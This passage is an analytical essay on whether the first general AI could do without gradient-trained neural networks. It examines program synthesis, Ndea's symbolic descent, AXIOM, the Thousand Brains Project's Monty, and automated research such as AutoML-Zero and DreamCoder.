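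A general AI could work the same way, as in the earlier example of a rule-based planner that needs a network to read documents and interpret pictures. The component claim would then be true, but not the core claim. If engineers later found a good non-neural way to do both tasks, they could build another general AI without any gradient-trained network.

Geometry and chess suit this plan unusually well. People can state their rules exactly, a program can check the result with little computation, and experts have spent decades working out what makes a move or construction promising. Most intellectual work includes turning a vague request into a problem that a program could check. People translated the olympiad questions into formal statements for AlphaProof, and people write the scoring programs for AlphaEvolve. If a general AI did this itself, the network that interpreted the request and chose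 the formal problem would do much more than a sensor does.

The network's share of the work has also grown in some areas. Language models can now write olympiad proofs without Lean, and a transformer can play strong chess without search. But designers may still prefer a smaller network, because symbolic programs often need less computing power and are easier to verify. The solver by Duan and colleagues runs on ordinary processors without a graphics chip. If rules like the solver's could be found for law, engineering and medicine, the core claim would be in serious doubt. Language models may be the most practical way to find such rules, since they can already write and test programs. A general AI that kept a language model to write rules for each new subject would still depend on a gradient-trained network.

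## Could a learner without neural networks take over?

The geometry solver in the previous section has no neural network, but people wrote its rules, and it can't learn another subject. The component claim would fail only if the first general AI could learn and do most intellectual work without any gradient-trained network. A few groups are working on learners that might eventually do this. The best known is Ndea, a laboratory founded by the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop and François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI test.

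### Chollet's two plans

Chollet's earlier plan kept neural networks. The *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes program synthesis as a complement to deep learning rather than a replacement. Program synthesis searches for a short program that fits a set of examples. He thinks each method is bad at what the other does well. Sorting a list is easy for a short program and hard for a network. But a programmer who tried to recognise handwritten digits without machine learning might write thousands of lines and reach 90% accuracy, which a small network easily beats.

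He proposed that the networks handle perception and guide the search by suggesting which programs to try, much as an experienced programmer considers only a handful of approaches. According to The Decoder, the system would also save useful pieces of code in a library and build later programs from them.

In a March 2026 interview, Chollet described a more radical approach, and the show notes for Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* list a segment on "Replacing neural nets with compact symbolic programs". A week later, Ndea called the project "An alternative to Deep Learning itself". According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatically generated summary of the interview, the lab wants to replace the fitted curve with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, and gradient descent with a method called "symbolic descent". The summary also reports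 that he gives the approach a 10–15% chance of success and thinks general AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, plus a large store of knowledge. It gets the lab's name wrong, so these details may also be wrong. None of these sources gives the steps of symbolic descent or a test result.

It isn't clear that Ndea has dropped neural networks from its plan. After the interview, it still described its work as "Deep Learning-guided Program Synthesis" in its online profile, and in February it had advertised for someone with deep-learning expertise to improve its program search. Y Combinator's *Ndea*, the investor's page on the 15-person company, lists its first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis. The two plans may be compatible, because a neural network could help find a purely symbolic model.

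General AI has to keep learning, though. If it needed the network to find each new program, deleting the network would leave it unable to learn, and the component claim would hold. The store of knowledge would also have to handle seeing and hearing without networks. So Ndea could succeed and still not refute the claim. Suppose the chance of success is 15%, and that a successful system has an even chance of arriving before any other general AI and an even chance of needing no network. The claim would then fail by this route with a probability of 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%. The two even chances are guesses, but only quite different guesses would make the result large.

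### Few examples, many programs

Ndea wants the shortest model because of an older idea called minimum description length. You add up the bits needed to write down a program and to correct its mistakes, and prefer the program with the smallest total. Suppose the data are the even numbers from 2 to 2,000, with three misprints. Listing all 1,000 numbers at 11 bits each takes 11,000 bits. A program that counts in twos might take 100 bits, and each misprint adds about 21, with 10 for its position and 11 for the wrong value, for a total of about 163 bits.

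Short programs need little data because there are fewer of them to rule out. Imagine a language with 30 possible instructions at each step, so that there are 30ⁿ programs with n instructions. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on any one example, each example eliminates 99% of the wrong programs that are left. The table shows how many examples it takes to leave less than one wrong program on average, and how long a computer that tests a billion programs per second would need to try them all:

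| Instructions | Possible programs | Examples needed | Time to try every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 million | 4 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 8 | 7 days |
| 15 | 1.4 × 10²² | 12 | 455,000 years |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 15 | 11 trillion years |

Doubling the length of the program roughly doubles the number of examples but squares the number of programs to search.

The same count overestimates how many examples a neural network needs, because gradient descent doesn't pick at random among all the weights that fit the data. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, it gives about 2.4 million examples, but real networks often learn from far fewer examples than this count predicts. The argument for short programs also assumes that a short program exists for the task, as it does for sorting. Nobody knows a short program for recognising a face.

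Description length does give partial credit. A program that gets most of the even numbers right has a smaller total than one that gets few right, so a search could improve a program a little at a time. Presumably this is roughly what Ndea means by "descent". This kind of search wouldn't work on a problem like parity, where a nearly correct program scores no better than a wrong one. It also leaves credit assignment unsolved. Backpropagation computes which way to adjust every weight in one backward pass, but a program with 10,000 instructions has 290,000 neighbours that differ in one instruction, and without further clues the search has to run each of them to find out whether it is better. If no single change helps, there are about 42 billion pairs of changes to try.

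A library of reusable routines makes the search much shorter. Suppose a program of 20 instructions consists of four routines of five instructions each, and the system can learn each routine from an easier problem. Finding all four takes about 100 million tries. Adding them to the language gives it 34 instructions, and the whole program is then four steps long, one of 1.3 million possibilities. But if the library grows to 10,000 routines, there are 10¹⁶ four-step programs, and the system again needs good guesses about which to try.

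Kevin Ellis and colleagues tested this combination in *DreamCoder* (2021). Their system alternates between solving problems, adding routines to its library, and training a neural network to guess which routines a new problem needs. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes allowed for each, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It also learned to sort lists. Ellis and colleagues calculated that its sorting program would be 32 function calls long in the original language, and that blind search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. DreamCoder is good evidence for Chollet's earlier plan, in which a network guides the search. Symbolic descent would have to guide the search some other way or make guidance unnecessary.

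### Learning games without gradients

Learners without neural networks are already useful, especially on tables of data such as customer records. Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that combinations of decision trees still beat neural networks on typical tables with around 10,000 rows. But in 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial tables, beat the trees on tables of up to that size. Neither result is much evidence about general AI, because in both cases a person had already turned the problem into a table.

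A more relevant system starts from raw pixels. In *AXIOM* (2025), researchers led by the company VERSES describe an agent that learns simple video games without a neural network or gradient descent. It has four parts:

1. The first groups pixels into objects by their colour and position.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by their colour and shape.
3. The third holds a collection of simple movements, such as falling or sliding left.
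4. The fourth predicts which movement comes next and what reward will follow, given the object's state, the nearest other object and the player's action.

Each part is a mixture model, which describes data as coming from a set of clusters. When an observation fits none of the existing clusters well enough, AXIOM creates a new one. Every 500 frames, it also checks whether any clusters in the fourth part can be merged. For example, the player may lose a point each time a ball hits the bottom of the screen. AXIOM first stores hits at different places as separate events, and merging them produces the general rule that the player loses a point wherever the ball hits the bottom. To choose an action, AXIOM simulates many possible futures and favors those with a high predicted reward or from which it would learn something.

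The researchers compared AXIOM with two agents that train neural networks by backpropagation. BBF learns directly which actions pay off, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game, and the scores are total rewards averaged over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
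| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM beat both networks in six games, tied with the better one in two and came last in Drive and Cross, although the paper's text claims at least equal results in every game. In Impact the scores varied so much between runs that the lead over DreamerV3 may be luck. The leads in Hunt and Gold are far too large to be luck. A version of AXIOM that never merged clusters scored only 48 and 45 in those games, so the leads there depend on merging.

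AXIOM used less computation than DreamerV3 and probably more than BBF. On an Nvidia A100 chip, AXIOM took 18 milliseconds per step to update its model, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also took 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan each action, and BBF doesn't plan. A full run of 10,000 steps takes AXIOM 45 to 92 minutes, BBF about 23 minutes and DreamerV3 almost three hours.

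VERSES and its collaborators designed both the agent and the ten games, and ran all the comparisons themselves. Every object in the games is a single-coloured shape that moves smoothly and occasionally bumps into another, as AXIOM's four parts assume, whereas a network has to learn that objects exist. The two networks also improved after 10,000 steps in games where they had seemed to learn nothing up to that point.

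The AXIOM paper acknowledges that the system's assumptions about objects were built in, and it leaves Atari games and Minecraft, where DreamerV3 had already learned to collect diamonds, to future work. A photograph of a kitchen doesn't divide neatly into patches of one colour, so the easiest way to extend AXIOM to real scenes might be to put a trained network in front of it to find the objects. If general AI needed that network, the component claim would be true.

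### Monty and its maps of objects

Another learner without a neural network is modeled on the brain. Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project is based on the theory that the cortex consists of many copies of one small module, each of which learns complete models of objects by moving over them. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested the first implementation, called Monty, in *Thousand-Brains Systems*.

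Monty senses only a small patch of an object at a time. As its sensor moves across a mug, it records features such as the direction and curvature of the surface at each point on a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object later, it keeps a long list of hypotheses, each combining a possible object, its orientation and the sensor's position on it. Every movement adds evidence for some hypotheses and against others. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, Monty calculates where the two maps differ most and moves its sensor to where the handle should be. Several modules can sense different patches and pool their evidence.

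Learning a new object adds a new map and leaves the others alone, so Monty avoids catastrophic forgetting.

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty learned from 14 views of each object, then had to name it and work out its orientation in five new positions. The researchers compared Monty with carefully tuned vision transformers, some of which had already trained on 14 million photographs. They report that Monty compares favourably in how quickly it learns, how well it keeps learning and how little computation it uses.

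To keep the data similar, they limited how freely Monty could move and gave the networks only 1,078 pictures, with no altered copies. Engineers would normally give a network many more pictures to learn 77 objects. The task was also simpler than ordinary seeing, because each object appeared alone.

According to Hawkins's theory, people use the same kind of map for abstract ideas, including mathematics and society. If he is right, a successor to Monty might reason about a contract by moving through a map of it. The experiments don't test this, and it is unclear what the points on such a map would be or how Monty would find them. Leadholm and colleagues describe Monty as still at an early stage.

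### What automated research has found so far

Small teams built Monty and AXIOM, and these methods may be so far behind partly because few people work on them. AI systems that do AI research could change this by testing thousands of unusual ideas that are too risky for a doctoral thesis. They might also depend less on existing tools, since a system that can write its own fast chip code in an afternoon doesn't need to choose a method because the software for it already exists. Hooker's hardware lottery would then matter less, at least for software.

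But AI systems doing this research would be trained on papers mostly about neural networks and run by companies that own chips suited to them, which could steer the research toward neural networks. Testing would also limit the search. If an AI system invented 10,000 learning methods and a company tested each at a thousandth of the scale of its largest training run, the tests would take as much computation as ten of those runs. Much smaller tests are practical, but their results can be misleading. In the 1990s, when data and computing power were limited, support vector machines often looked better than neural networks.

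The results so far mostly favour gradients. In *AutoML-Zero*, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google (2020) started with empty code for setting up, predicting and learning, and evolved it by inserting, deleting and changing basic mathematical operations, none of which computed a gradient. Good algorithms were extremely rare, around one in 10¹² candidates even for some trivial tasks, but evolution still found a two-layer network and the steps for training it by backpropagation. Another evolved program, more elaborate than a plain network but also trained by gradients, classified 84.1% of small images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by people.

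This suggests that researchers don't use backpropagation only out of habit, but the experiment favoured it. The operations included multiplying tables of numbers, which suits neural networks, and the tasks that led to the two-layer network came from other neural networks. A search that began with operations on lists and symbols, and with puzzles instead of images, might have found something else.

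Later searches have been more restricted but have had better practical results. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search over programs to find Lion, an optimizer that changes every weight by the same amount and uses recent gradients only to choose the direction. The search took the gradient as its input, so it could only find new ways to use gradients.

In a more striking result, published in *Nature*, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a machine discover a rule for reinforcement learning. Many agents played games while a separate network, the meta-network, took their predictions and rewards as input and produced targets for their outputs. Each agent changed its weights by gradient descent to match its targets. The researchers then used gradients to improve the meta-network, based on how well the agents had learned. The resulting rule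 beat human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used to discover it.

The agents in this experiment use a learning rule that no person wrote, but both they and the meta-network are still gradient-trained networks. If the first general AI learned this way, the component claim and the core claim would both be true. The result does weaken the assumption that the important parts of a learning method must come from human insight, and the same approach could in principle apply to other kinds of learners.

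Automated research also helps improve neural networks. AlphaEvolve, for instance, sped up a routine used to train Google's language models. A successor therefore has to catch up with networks that are improving faster than before.

The component claim covers only the first general AI. If the system that discovers a better learner can already do most intellectual work, it is itself general AI and, judging by today's methods, probably a gradient-trained network, so its discovery comes too late to refute the claim. A learner discovered by AI could refute the claim only if the system that found it was good enough at research but still fell short in other kinds of work. That is quite possible, since AI research has unusually clear scores and a program can run many of the experiments. But the successor would have to be found, developed and trained in the limited period before gradient-trained systems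 became general.

### Could a network be rewritten as code?

AI systems could also replace the network without finding a new way to learn from scratch. They could work out how a trained network does things and write an ordinary program with the same skills. The resulting general AI would contain no neural networks, although they would have been used to develop it.

In one sense every network is already a program. For example, typing the weights of Karpathy's *microgpt* into its code as constants would not change what it computes. A real rewrite would need to replace most of the weights with rules that somebody could state separately.

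There is some evidence that networks contain such rules. Envisioning's glossary entry *Symbolic approximation* describes work by Tom McCoy and colleagues at Princeton (2026), who looked for equations that could replace parts of a network's behaviour. They tested small networks that manipulate lists and large language models that handle arithmetic, logic, computer code and ordinary language. In each case, the equation matched the network closely enough to replace it for the behaviour tested. Replacing a whole model would require far more rules, covering everything the model can do, including what nobody thought to test.

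Other researchers have replaced the small ordinary networks in up to seven layers of a language model with fitted formulas, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This made the model 2–19% faster. If rewriting gets much harder as more of the network is replaced, the result will be a smaller network with some code around it.

Companies have a good reason to try moving work from neural networks to ordinary code, which is often much cheaper to run. An ordinary program sorts 1,000 numbers with about 10,000 comparisons. A language model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion operations per token, so reading the numbers and writing them out in order takes at least 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 40 billion times as many. When a system does the same job often, it makes sense to have the network write a program once and then reuse it. After a few years, code might do nearly all of a general AI's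 routine work.

Some skills probably won't fit into readable code. People tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects in photographs, but the rules grew long without becoming reliable. An AI system could write far more rules than people can, perhaps millions, and check them against the network. But a program with ten million small exceptions and finely adjusted thresholds may lose the advantages of being symbolic.

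Learning is the harder part to replace. A program that could do everything a network could do in 2030 would be out of date by 2031, and it wouldn't be general AI under the definition used here unless it could also learn. Engineers could solve this by keeping the network to write new code, but then the network would be a component again. To leave it out, they would have to reproduce its ability to learn in code too, which brings back the problem of searching through programs without a network to guide the search. A fair test would be to delete the network and then give the code a job that didn't exist when the network wrote it.
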